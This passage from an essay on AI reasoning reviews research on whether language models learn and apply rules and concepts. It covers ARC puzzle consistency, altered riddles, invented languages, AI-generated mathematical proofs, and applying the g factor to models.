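An ARC puzzle usually has only one or two test grids, so a high score doesn't show how often a model would get the same puzzle right on further grids. Mondorf and colleagues built ConceptARC-100, a set of puzzles that measures this. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "center" and "count", with 100 puzzles for each. Every puzzle has three examples and ten test grids.

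A program generates each puzzle from three components. The layout determines what is in the grid, the selector picks out certain objects, and the action changes them. In the puzzle with the yellow rectangle, the selector is "inside the rectangle" and the action is "turn green". Replacing the selector with "above the reference object" gives a puzzle about a different concept. The researchers checked all 1,600 puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2 percent that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator identified the intended concept 96.75 percent of the time.

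The best of the eight language models, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.48 percent of the tests correctly. It did much better on some concepts than on others:

| Concept | Accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|
| Center | 83.27% |
| Above and below | 73.40% |
| Order | 40.27% |
| Same or different | 36.27% |
| Count | 33.30% |

The first two concepts depend mostly on where things are in the grid, while the others require the model to compare or count objects. The counting result may be partly due to the format, because the answer has to appear as colored stripes drawn over the grid. The result for "same or different" is more surprising, since the models in Yang et al.'s experiments easily recognized repeated tokens. But two identical shapes in a grid are separate groups of numbers, which the model has to recognize as objects before it can compare them.

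Qwen3.5-27B got at least one test right on 93.21 percent of the puzzles but all ten right on only 23.17 percent, so on about 70 percent it was right on some tests and wrong on others. Its average accuracy per test was 63.48 percent. If it had learned each puzzle's rule either perfectly or not at all, it would have got all ten tests right on about 63 percent of the puzzles and none right on the rest. If it had made random slips at the same rate on every puzzle, it would have got all ten right on only about 1 percent (0.6348 to the tenth power). The actual figure of 23.17 percent is between these two.

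Faulty puzzles can't explain most of this, because on 68.88 percent of them, every test was solved by at least one model. A better explanation may be that three examples did not give the models a precise enough rule. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network with about 18 million weights from scratch on the puzzles. It got all ten tests right on 2 percent of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and on 58.3 percent when given 24, more than any of the language models. The small network seems to have learned partial rules, like "near the middle" for "inside", which the extra examples corrected. This is only indirect evidence about the language models, which were not given 24 examples.

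Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how Qwen3.5-27B represented the puzzles. They took its activations after the third example and measured how often two puzzles with the same label were closer together than two with different labels. Chance would be 50 percent. In the layer with the clearest grouping, the figure was 73.4 percent when the label was the action and 64.5 percent when it was the concept. Puzzles whose action was moving objects tended to lie close together, even if one involved objects inside a box and the other involved objects above a line. Visual similarity explained little of this, since the figure for actions only fell to 71.6 percent when the comparison was limited to puzzles that looked alike.

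The model seems to represent "move" or "recolor" similarly across different scenes, which is some evidence that it has these concepts. It groups the puzzles less by "inside" or "above", the concepts the benchmark's designers had in mind. Nobody has yet swapped the activations that seem to encode "move" or "recolor" between puzzles, so we don't know whether the model uses them to find its answer.

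The language models in the study all have public weights and are far from the strongest available. On ARC-AGI-2, the newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4 percent, while GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent. The 23 percent figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for leading models, which may well apply most of these rules consistently. But the study shows that a model can have a respectable average and still be inconsistent on most puzzles. A leading model's score on one or two grids per puzzle doesn't rule out the same inconsistency.

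### Riddles with the trick removed

A model may also have learned a rule but fail to recognize that it applies. Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is that Monday comes after Sunday.

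Nine language models and 100 people made opposite mistakes:

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had nearly always looked for a trick, probably in part because they had memorized the original. Given the first 40 percent of each original riddle, some models could complete up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

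The models know that Monday follows Sunday, so their error was in choosing which rule to apply. Memorization doesn't make this error inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had memorized equally many riddles, but Gemini got 86 percent of the altered ones right and Claude only 35 percent. None of the models reasoned at length before answering. Doing so might have helped them notice the change.

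Some of the mistakes are also understandable, because people rarely ask how a man who arrived on Sunday could leave on Monday unless there is a catch. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that expecting a trick may be a sensible guess from past riddles, but reply that the models still did not check whether this question called for one. People given the same odd questions mostly answered them literally, which supports the reply.

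### Rules for languages that don't exist

"Stochastic parrot" is a popular name for a model that only recombines words according to how often they occur together. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to five models without giving any examples of correct output. They chose rules that conflict with the patterns of ordinary text, so that the models could not rely on those patterns.

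In one task, the prompt contained a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When GPT-4o had to write a story in a language made from these pairs, they accounted for about 57 percent of the letter pairs in its typical story. When it had the same list but had to write in English, they accounted for 0.2 percent, so it was not merely echoing its prompt. Another task required adding an irrelevant verb to every verb in a story. All five models chose less closely related verbs when the instructions stressed that the added verb should have nothing to do with the original.

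In the hardest tasks, models translated between two invented systems while following about 15 rules at once. The first system marked the past tense with -qw, the present with -jx and the future with -kz. The second used -jx for the past, -kz for the present and -qw for the future. Copying -qw from the first system to the second would turn the past into the future, so a model had to identify the tense and then find the new ending. When Qwen3 reasoned before answering, its translation sometimes matched the answer key exactly.

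A second translation task had 17 rules but used mainly numbers and punctuation marks, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3's typical answer scored 0.65 when it reasoned first. GPT-4o's scored 0.06, and those of two weaker models, OLMo and Llama, scored 0. The number of rules was nearly the same as before, so the strange symbols probably account for much of the drop. A strictly symbolic rule would work equally well with any marks.

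Zimmerman and colleagues argue that imperfect answers don't show that a model failed to represent the rule. The exact translations support this argument, since a model could hardly satisfy so many unfamiliar rules by chance. The partial scores are less convincing, because an answer can resemble the key without following most of the rules. All of these models are well behind the current best.

### A missing rule, a wrong rule or a slip

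A model that gets only some cases right may have no rule, or it may have the right rule and sometimes misapply it. The puzzles with the yellow rectangle suggest that it may also consistently apply a slightly wrong rule. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish these possibilities, but the pattern of mistakes can help.

Random slips differ between attempts, so a vote among several attempts removes most of them, as it did with the tower of 20 disks. A wrong rule produces the same mistake every time, so voting only makes the model more confident in it. More examples should help correct a wrong rule, as they did for the small network, but would do little to reduce slips. If a model has the right rule but follows a stronger habit, it should improve when prompted to look again, like the people who reconsidered their answers about the painting.

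The claim that models have no rules now looks defensible only for weak models on strange tasks, as when OLMo and Llama work with the numbers and punctuation. It can't explain how a model learns an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people need. The same reasoning would also wrongly imply that people who call 798 odd have no rule for even numbers.

Still, the evidence does not show that models apply rules as reliably as a logic engine. They depend on familiar symbols, expected formats and memories of similar problems, roughly as connectionists predict and advocates of neurosymbolic systems fear. How much the remaining errors matter depends on their consequences, and a rare mistake at work can be expensive. It also depends on their cause, since repeated attempts can fix a slip but someone has to notice a wrong rule. Running the strongest models several times on all ten tests of each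 ConceptARC-100 puzzle would show whether their remaining errors are slips or wrong rules.

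## What AI proofs in mathematics show about conceptual reasoning

An ARC puzzle has a rule that its designer chose, built from ideas like "inside" that every solver already has. Research mathematics can demand more, because a problem sometimes stays unsolved until somebody defines a new kind of object. In 2026 language models solved hundreds of open problems, including the most famous one. To find out what these proofs reveal about concepts, we have to separate three abilities:

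- **Using** a concept means applying a definition that somebody else supplied. Anyone who knows what a prime number is can work out that 91 isn't prime, because it equals 7 × 13.
- **Connecting** concepts means finding that ideas from different subjects fit together, as when someone uses algebra to answer a question about circles.
- **Inventing** a concept means defining a kind of object that nobody had defined before, as somebody once did with prime numbers.

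Gangloff (2026) argues in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* that a system can be good at using concepts, and at some ways of connecting them, without being able to invent any.

### The Jacobian counterexample

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns maps that send each point of a space to a point of the same space, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If it is never zero, the map flattens no region, and points that start very close together end up in different places. Keller's conjecture implies that if the Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two points, however far apart, can end up in the same place.

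A spiral ramp in a parking garage shows why this isn't obvious. On a plan drawn from above, nearby spots on the ramp always appear at different points, but a car on the second floor appears at the same point as the car directly below it.

In July 2026 Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, found a map that breaks the conjecture. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), reports that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had asked whether a counterexample could exist. Mathew's friend Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, passed the task to the model. The map sends a point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

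1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so it doubles the volume of every tiny region and turns it into its mirror image. But it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of the image is −1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × 1/4 = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second coordinate is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

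Checking the map takes a few minutes, but finding it was much harder. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, calculates in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the Jacobian of a map like this could contain 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which have to cancel. Three typical formulas of the same degree in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each. Tao therefore thinks brute force was very unlikely to find the example.

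A geometric explanation soon followed, and Tao rewrote it so that as little as possible seemed to work by coincidence. His version replaces ordinary three-dimensional space with an equivalent curved space inside five dimensions. The problem is then to find a map that keeps nearby points separate but sends some distant points to the same place, as the plan of the garage does.

We don't know whether the model had a geometric picture like this, because the formulas don't show how it found them. Something must have narrowed the search, which suggests that the model could use the relevant concepts well. But it didn't need a new concept, since Keller's question already defined what would count as an answer.

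### Whether models mainly find counterexamples

The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more refutations that followed in late July, of conjectures that were 30 and 153 years old. This pattern supported an unflattering explanation of AI's success, that a system might find a counterexample by trying many combinations of familiar parts. A single map is enough to refute a claim about all maps, but proving the claim may require an idea that covers every case. In August, Gangloff wrote that nearly all the headline discoveries in which an AI system had chosen what to search for were single objects, like such a map.

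OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 provided a much larger sample. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gives the total as 377 results. The first count breaks down as follows, with some numbers calculated from percentages:

| | Problems |
|---|---|
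| Posed to the model | about 4,000 |
| Solved at least in part | 372 |
| Solved completely | about 234 (63%) |
| Solved in special cases | about 100 (27%) |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 (21%) |
| Accompanied by a complete proof in Lean | about 156 (42%) |

Most of the results are therefore general proofs. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tested the same idea on open problems ranked by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people produced over the past decade. This count isn't independent of the first, because its period includes the October release. But neither count supports the idea that models depend on counterexamples more than people do.

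A general proof doesn't always need a new concept, however. We can prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even by writing them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, since the sum is 2(a + b + 1). This proof covers infinitely many cases using only school algebra. Mathematicians therefore have to examine a model's proofs to learn whether it invented a new concept.

The model also made no progress on about 91 percent of the problems. OpenAI chose the list, but the model's successes may still be concentrated on problems that happened to be solvable with existing methods. The release shows there were many such problems, including some that experts had thought were out of reach.

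### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

One of these results is especially useful as evidence because number theorists have studied its proof. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they are all on its center line. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a sliver at the strip's edges that narrows with height.

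According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's 199-page proof excludes zeros from an eighth of the strip on each side. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^80, the error is at most about 10^70. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce this bound to about 10^40.

Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relies on hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques contributed to the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas."

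The release also contains a surprising connection between two problems that Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), considers as different as two problems can be. OpenAI's model used Sauer's favorite trick for studying manifolds, spaces that look flat from close up, in its solutions to both. The trick replaces the manifold with a layered object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods.

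Another proof concerns whether a program can tell if any given equation, such as y² = x³ − 2, has a solution. That equation has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can do this for every equation when the solutions must be whole numbers. The question for fractions remained open because nobody could find a suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers among the fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof doesn't need such a formula, though it relies on two other new results from the same release.

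Language models have a clear advantage in finding links between distant fields. As Gangloff observes, learning one field well enough to contribute to it can take most of a mathematician's career, so few people know enough to notice such links. A model trained on the literature of many fields doesn't face this limit, but it still has to pick promising combinations of techniques. A list of 10,000 techniques contains almost 50 million pairs, and most of them are useless for any given problem. Lampinen regards the ability to pick the promising ones as central to mathematical intelligence.

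### The difference between a link and a new idea

Gangloff distinguishes two ways of connecting fields of mathematics. Some connections can be found using existing theory. In 2021, for example, a neural network found a strong correlation between algebraic and geometric measurements of knots that mathematicians already knew how to calculate, and people then worked out a theorem that explained the correlation. Harder connections require new theory, which takes a new concept. Gangloff expects current systems to succeed at finding the first kind of connection but not at developing the theory needed for the second.

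Group theory is one of Gangloff's examples of a new concept. By 1824 mathematicians knew that no general formula made of roots and ordinary arithmetic solves every equation of the fifth degree. Such formulas do solve some of these equations, such as x⁵ = 2, which has the solution ⁵√2, but not others, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. A longer list of examples could not explain the difference. Évariste Galois explained it by associating each equation with a group, the set of ways to rearrange its solutions without disturbing the algebraic relations between them. Whether a formula exists depends on the structure of the group. Mathematicians have since used groups for problems unrelated to fifth-degree equations.

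Gangloff suggests that we can recognize a new concept after its invention because it tends to be short and to make other results possible, whereas a counterexample, like the three formulas for the Jacobian map, tends to be long and specific to one problem.

The best candidate from the October release is part of the quasi-Riemann proof. Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves a new sieve, a method for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain factors. The oldest sieve finds the primes by crossing out multiples of 2, then of 3, and so on. According to the paper, its contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. This sounds more like building a connection between two ideas than noticing that they already fit.

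A new sieve is still a new version of a familiar kind of tool, and Leech and colleagues tentatively rate the paper's originality as low. Four other papers in the release cite the quasi-Riemann result, but they may use only the theorem, not the method behind it. If mathematicians start using the sieve on unrelated problems, the case for calling it a new concept will be much stronger.

Gangloff also claims that if models only recombine what they have learned, they cannot, in principle, invent a concept. The weak point is the premise. Part of the evidence for it is a study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found bags of heuristics in much smaller models that had to answer arithmetic problems immediately. Gangloff also concedes that every definition is built from existing ones. Modern textbooks define a group as a set with an operation that satisfies a few simple conditions, each easy to state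 in older terms. The hard part was seeing that this particular combination was worth naming. If so, inventing a concept may mean choosing unusually well among combinations, and a system that improves at choosing could gradually become able to do it.

Gangloff accepts that the claim is a bet, which would be lost if a model proposed a new kind of object that later proved fruitful. No result from 2026 clearly meets this standard yet, but a few months is too short to judge. After Galois died in 1832, mathematicians took decades to appreciate what groups could do. OpenAI also gave its model problems to solve rather than asking it to develop theories, so the release is a poor measure of how well it could develop them.

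### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers the next day and confirmed that every step is valid.

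Alpöge didn't publish a version in ordinary language, at first explaining that it would fill more than 250,000 pages. Many people took this seriously, and he later apologized and said the number was a joke, as 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026) reports. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

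This result addresses the doubt that the company behind the October release may have tried thousands of problems and solved only those that suited its model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, makes this case in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He writes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI, so nobody can say that it became a test only after a model had passed.

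The proof is less useful as evidence about concepts than the quasi-Riemann one, however, because nobody has yet explained how it works. The main clue is Alpöge's account. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This sounds like another connection between existing ideas, with a person choosing the direction for at least part of the search.

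Experts are also poor at predicting where a new concept will be necessary. In August, Claude raised the proven share of zeros on the center line to 67.2 percent, after 650 failed ideas. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the Riemann hypothesis. He may well have been right about those approaches, but Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the hypothesis within three months.

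Researchers could look for new concepts in the Lean code, because every definition in it must be explicit. They could list the definitions that are not in Lean's standard library and count how many later steps depend on each. By Gangloff's criterion, a new concept should appear as a short definition that much of the proof depends on. Many of the listed definitions would only be abbreviations, so a mathematician would have to judge whether any helped with other problems. The code may also contain a lot of clutter, since Alpöge has said he would bet that most of it is unnecessary.

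### How models prove Euclid's theorems

Such a long proof raises the question of whether models use concepts differently from people. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, using Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook that derives 465 propositions from a short list of definitions and assumptions. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to prove every proposition using only the definitions, assumptions and earlier propositions. They then compared the citations in each proof with those in Thomas Heath's standard English edition.

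The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of items that both proofs cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, they share two of four items, so the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap was about 0.68 between separate runs of Opus 4.6, but only about 0.37 between those runs and the human proofs.

The models' proofs relied much more than the human proofs on Euclid's definitions and basic assumptions, a style Li and colleagues call "building from the ground up". These made up about 40 percent of Opus 4.6's citations, compared with 13 percent in the human proofs, which mostly cited earlier theorems.

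The difference is greatest in Proposition 5.18, where the human and AI proofs cite nothing in common. In modern terms, the proposition states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. For instance, 2 is to 1 as 6 is to 3, so 3 is to 1 as 9 is to 3. Euclid assumes the conclusion is false and uses three earlier theorems to derive a contradiction. The AI proof uses Euclid's definition of proportion, which says that a is to b as c is to d if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma is larger than, equal to or smaller than nb exactly when mc is, respectively, larger than, equal to or smaller than nd.

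A direct proof of this kind might go as follows:

1. Take any whole numbers m and n. We have to show that m(a + b) compares with nb in the same way as m(c + d) compares with nd.
2. If n is no larger than m, then m(a + b) is larger than nb, because mb alone is at least as large as nb. For the same reason, m(c + d) is larger than nd.
3. If n is larger than m, subtract mb from the first pair and md from the second. This leaves ma to compare with (n − m)b, and mc to compare with (n − m)d.
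4. Since a is to b as c is to d, these two comparisons have the same result.

Applying a definition directly is a way of using a concept, and arguably a purer one than citing a theorem, so models that rebuild everything from the foundations don't necessarily lack higher-level concepts. They may have less need for shortcuts, because they can rebuild a chain of steps in a minute or two, whereas people prove theorems partly to avoid repeating the work.

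The difference is also partly due to what each proof states explicitly. The researchers told the models to list everything they used, whereas Heath often leaves obvious definitions unstated. About 68 percent of the Opus 4.6 proofs followed the same argument as the human proof and differed only in how much detail they cited. About 27 percent took a different route, compared with 7 percent of the Fable 5.1 proofs.

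The figure of 0.68 comes from comparing a model with itself, so it overstates how similar AI systems are in general. Li and colleagues did find, though, that different models resembled one another more than they resembled Heath. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference, so the study shows a fairly stable habit. Euclid had already defined every concept the models needed, so the study can't show whether they would invent their own.

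### Proofs that nobody understands

Some mathematicians and philosophers think many AI proofs lack the most valuable part of a proof. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses OpenAI's proof from September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question was whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the equations break down, and the answer was yes. The paper compares this to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

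The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish two senses of proof. In the logical sense, a proof is a series of valid steps that a machine can check. In the other sense, a proof must be intelligible, so that mathematicians can grasp why the theorem is true, explain it to one another and apply the ideas elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without understanding its main ideas. Now AI can write Lean proofs that are valid but not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that AI has given an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but hasn't really solved it. They make a similar case about the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

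Tao (2026) takes a related position in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a public lecture. He argues that solving problems was a good measure of progress as long as it also produced new techniques, trained students and led to textbooks. AI can now produce proofs faster than anyone can absorb them. Tao would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. He thinks the most valuable stage is the slowest, in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, find the right proof and connect it with neighboring results.

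This is a strong argument about what mathematics is for, but it mostly concerns readers rather than the reasoner. If a mathematician writes a correct proof in a language nobody else can read, the proof is useless to colleagues, but its author still had the ideas. Similarly, few people would say that Srinivasa Ramanujan lacked concepts, even though, as Gangloff recalls, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood spent years proving claims that he had reached by an intuition they couldn't fully reconstruct.

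Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, supports this reply in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He expects that once mathematicians understood the clever new ideas in OpenAI's papers, they could use them to do all sorts of new things. If he is right, the papers already contain these ideas, even if most people haven't understood them. Number theorists began to unpack the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, so at least one of the most important AI proofs is intelligible enough for experts.

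Understanding may matter to the reasoner as well. The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people can't separate understanding from usefulness, since someone who lacks a crucial idea won't know which question to ask next. If this also applies to models, a system that proved theorems without understanding them should have trouble building on its results. The proof about equations with fractions is a small piece of evidence against this, because it builds on two other results from the same release. But people chose the question, so the proof doesn't show that a model can decide which questions are worth asking.

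Poor explanations are also only weak evidence of poor understanding. Tao complains that AI-written proofs dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the novel ones. We might expect a model that knew which steps were new to point them out. But human experts often explain badly too, and Tao learned a great deal from papers by Jean Bourgain that had frustrated him as a young man. Clear explanations matter more because we need them to gather evidence. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, we couldn't tell whether the proof contained a new concept until somebody could explain it.

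### Deriving general relativity from what was known in 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test of invention. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The system would have to get through roughly these steps:

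1. A person in a falling box feels no weight, and a person in a box that a rocket pulls through empty space feels heavy. Inside a small closed box, no experiment can distinguish gravity from acceleration. This is the equivalence principle.
2. In the accelerating box, a beam of light appears to curve, so gravity must bend light too.
3. Gravity may therefore not be a force at all. A falling object may be following the straightest possible path through curved space and time.
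4. The system then needs equations that relate the curvature to the matter present and agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak.

The result would be easy to check. Astronomers knew in 1911 that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain, and general relativity gives that number. Unlike the Jacobian problem, the test could not be solved by searching for an object that meets an agreed definition, because the idea of gravity itself has to change.

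Gangloff discusses a paper by Tom Zahavy that treats Einstein's discovery of the equivalence principle as the clearest example of what language models lack. In Zahavy's view, the principle was itself a premise, so it came from neither data nor deduction. Einstein reached it by imagining what a falling person would feel, and Zahavy thinks a machine would need a realistic simulation of the physical world to do the same. Gangloff replies that mathematicians form new concepts in several ways, so success or failure in physics wouldn't settle what models can do in mathematics.

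A system trained on everything up to 1911 could read Einstein's equivalence principle, published in 1907, and the mathematics of curved spaces, which was already decades old. Much of the work left in deriving general relativity would be connecting the two, which models already do well, and then finding the right equations. A cutoff of 1906 would be a stricter test of invention.

A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, and a system might fail for lack of data. A success would be convincing only if the training text contained no later knowledge, for example in a modern preface to an old book. The examiners would also have to decide how much to tell the system. If they asked it for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity, they would be giving it a problem that Einstein had to recognize for himself.

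## Whether tasks that demand high g from people are the hard ones for machines

Tasks that demand high general intelligence (g) from people may not be the hardest ones for machines, because g describes how people differ from one another, and machines may differ from people in other ways. Hardly anyone could derive general relativity or prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it still seems natural to expect machines to master such work last. The term "high-g task" suggests, more generally, that if people's performance on a task depends heavily on their general intelligence, anything that attempts the task needs general intelligence too.

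### Getting g from a table of correlations

Suppose many people take three tests, and their scores have these correlations (the numbers are invented but fairly typical):

| | Matrices | Vocabulary | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

A psychologist can try to explain all three correlations with a single hidden factor. Each test's correlation with the factor is called its loading. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. The loading of the matrices test must then be √(0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42) = 0.8, and the same method gives 0.7 for vocabulary and 0.6 for arithmetic. Multiplying the loadings in pairs gives the correlations in the table.

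Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49 and 36 percent, or about 50 percent on average. With more tests there is usually no exact solution, so a computer searches for the loadings that fit best.

A good fit doesn't show that the factor is a single thing in the brain. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many independent abilities can produce the same pattern. If the mind had 100 unrelated abilities and every test drew on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though this mind has no general ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical pattern, which is very well established, from the claim that one mental capacity causes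 it, which psychologists still dispute.

The g factor also gives no information about abilities that everybody has. Almost every adult can tell a dog from a cat, so scores on a test of this ability would hardly vary and could not correlate with anything. Telling them apart would count as a low-g task however much computation it takes. Repeating a list of digits backwards is a fairly good measure of g in people but trivial for a computer.

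### What makes Raven's matrices hard

Raven's Progressive Matrices are among the best single measures of g. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. In an easy example, every row contains a circle, a square and a triangle in some order, and the figures have one stripe in the first column, two in the second and three in the third. If the bottom row begins with a one-striped square and a two-striped circle, the answer is a triangle with three stripes.

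In 1990 Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell studied what makes some Raven's matrices problems harder than others by writing two rule-based programs to solve them. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of 34 problems, about as many as the typical college student in their study, and BETTERAVEN solved 32, like the best students. BETTERAVEN could find a more abstract kind of rule, in which a feature appears in two figures of each row and is missing from the third. It also managed its goals better, so it could work out one rule at a time without losing track of the others. The students' errors on the matrices correlated at 0.77 with their errors on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires keeping track of many nested goals but little discovery of rules.

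More than thirty years ago, a hand-written program could therefore match good students on a highly g-loaded test. But the researchers had given it a description of every figure, along with the kinds of rule to look for. The programs could not see the figures at all, which nearly everyone who takes the test can do easily.

Language models still show some of this reversal. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models Raven-style problems both as pictures and as strings of characters. People average 81 percent on the pictures, but nine people who tried the multiple-choice text version averaged 43 percent. The models generally did better with text, the format people found harder, and Grok 4 Fast got 69 percent of the text problems right. However, the two sets of problems were not identical, and nine people is a very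 small sample.

### Complex jobs

Linda Gottfredson extended the argument from tests to jobs in *Why g matters* (1997). She described g as essentially the ability to deal with complexity and cited evidence that it predicts performance better in complex jobs than in simple ones. Complex jobs require people to reason, make judgments, learn new information quickly and handle unexpected situations.

This is good evidence about which jobs are demanding for people, but some of the complexity comes from human limits that machines don't share. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, which is partly why managing goals is difficult, whereas a language model can work with hundreds of pages of text.

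Another of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests illustrates the difference. The player opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, and loses points for reopening boxes that cannot contain one. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so remembering was most of their difficulty. The models always had the record, but several still scored near zero when shown a picture of twelve boxes. Adding a text description of the same boxes raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information.

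### A general factor among language models

Researchers have also applied factor analysis to models' test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 models and 12 tests, including school mathematics, history and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A single factor accounted for about 66 percent of the differences in scores. Haznitrama and colleagues found a factor that accounted for 75 percent of the differences among 156 models on ten tests.

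These results show that a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others, but not which tests are hard for models. The general factor could be just as strong if every model did worse at finding tokens in boxes than at proving theorems.

The factor may also come from shared training data rather than general intelligence. Most language models train on overlapping collections of internet text, which may give them similar strengths. In an interview with Epoch AI before the 2026 theorems, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that the leading models varied much less in their approach than mathematicians do, and tended to solve the same problems.

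Model size is another possible cause. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies appears to be largely a stand-in for size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of weights correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so size would account for about 29 percent of the differences in the factor, a substantial share that still leaves most of them unexplained.

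Later models also tend to be better at everything, which makes any two tests correlate. Krakauer measured this effect using 19 models and five tests. The first factor accounted for 90 percent of the differences in the raw scores, and for 77 percent after he removed each test's average improvement over time. Progress therefore inflates the factor but does not fully account for it. Removing the trend does not correct for shared training data, however.

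### Whether the factor is breaking up

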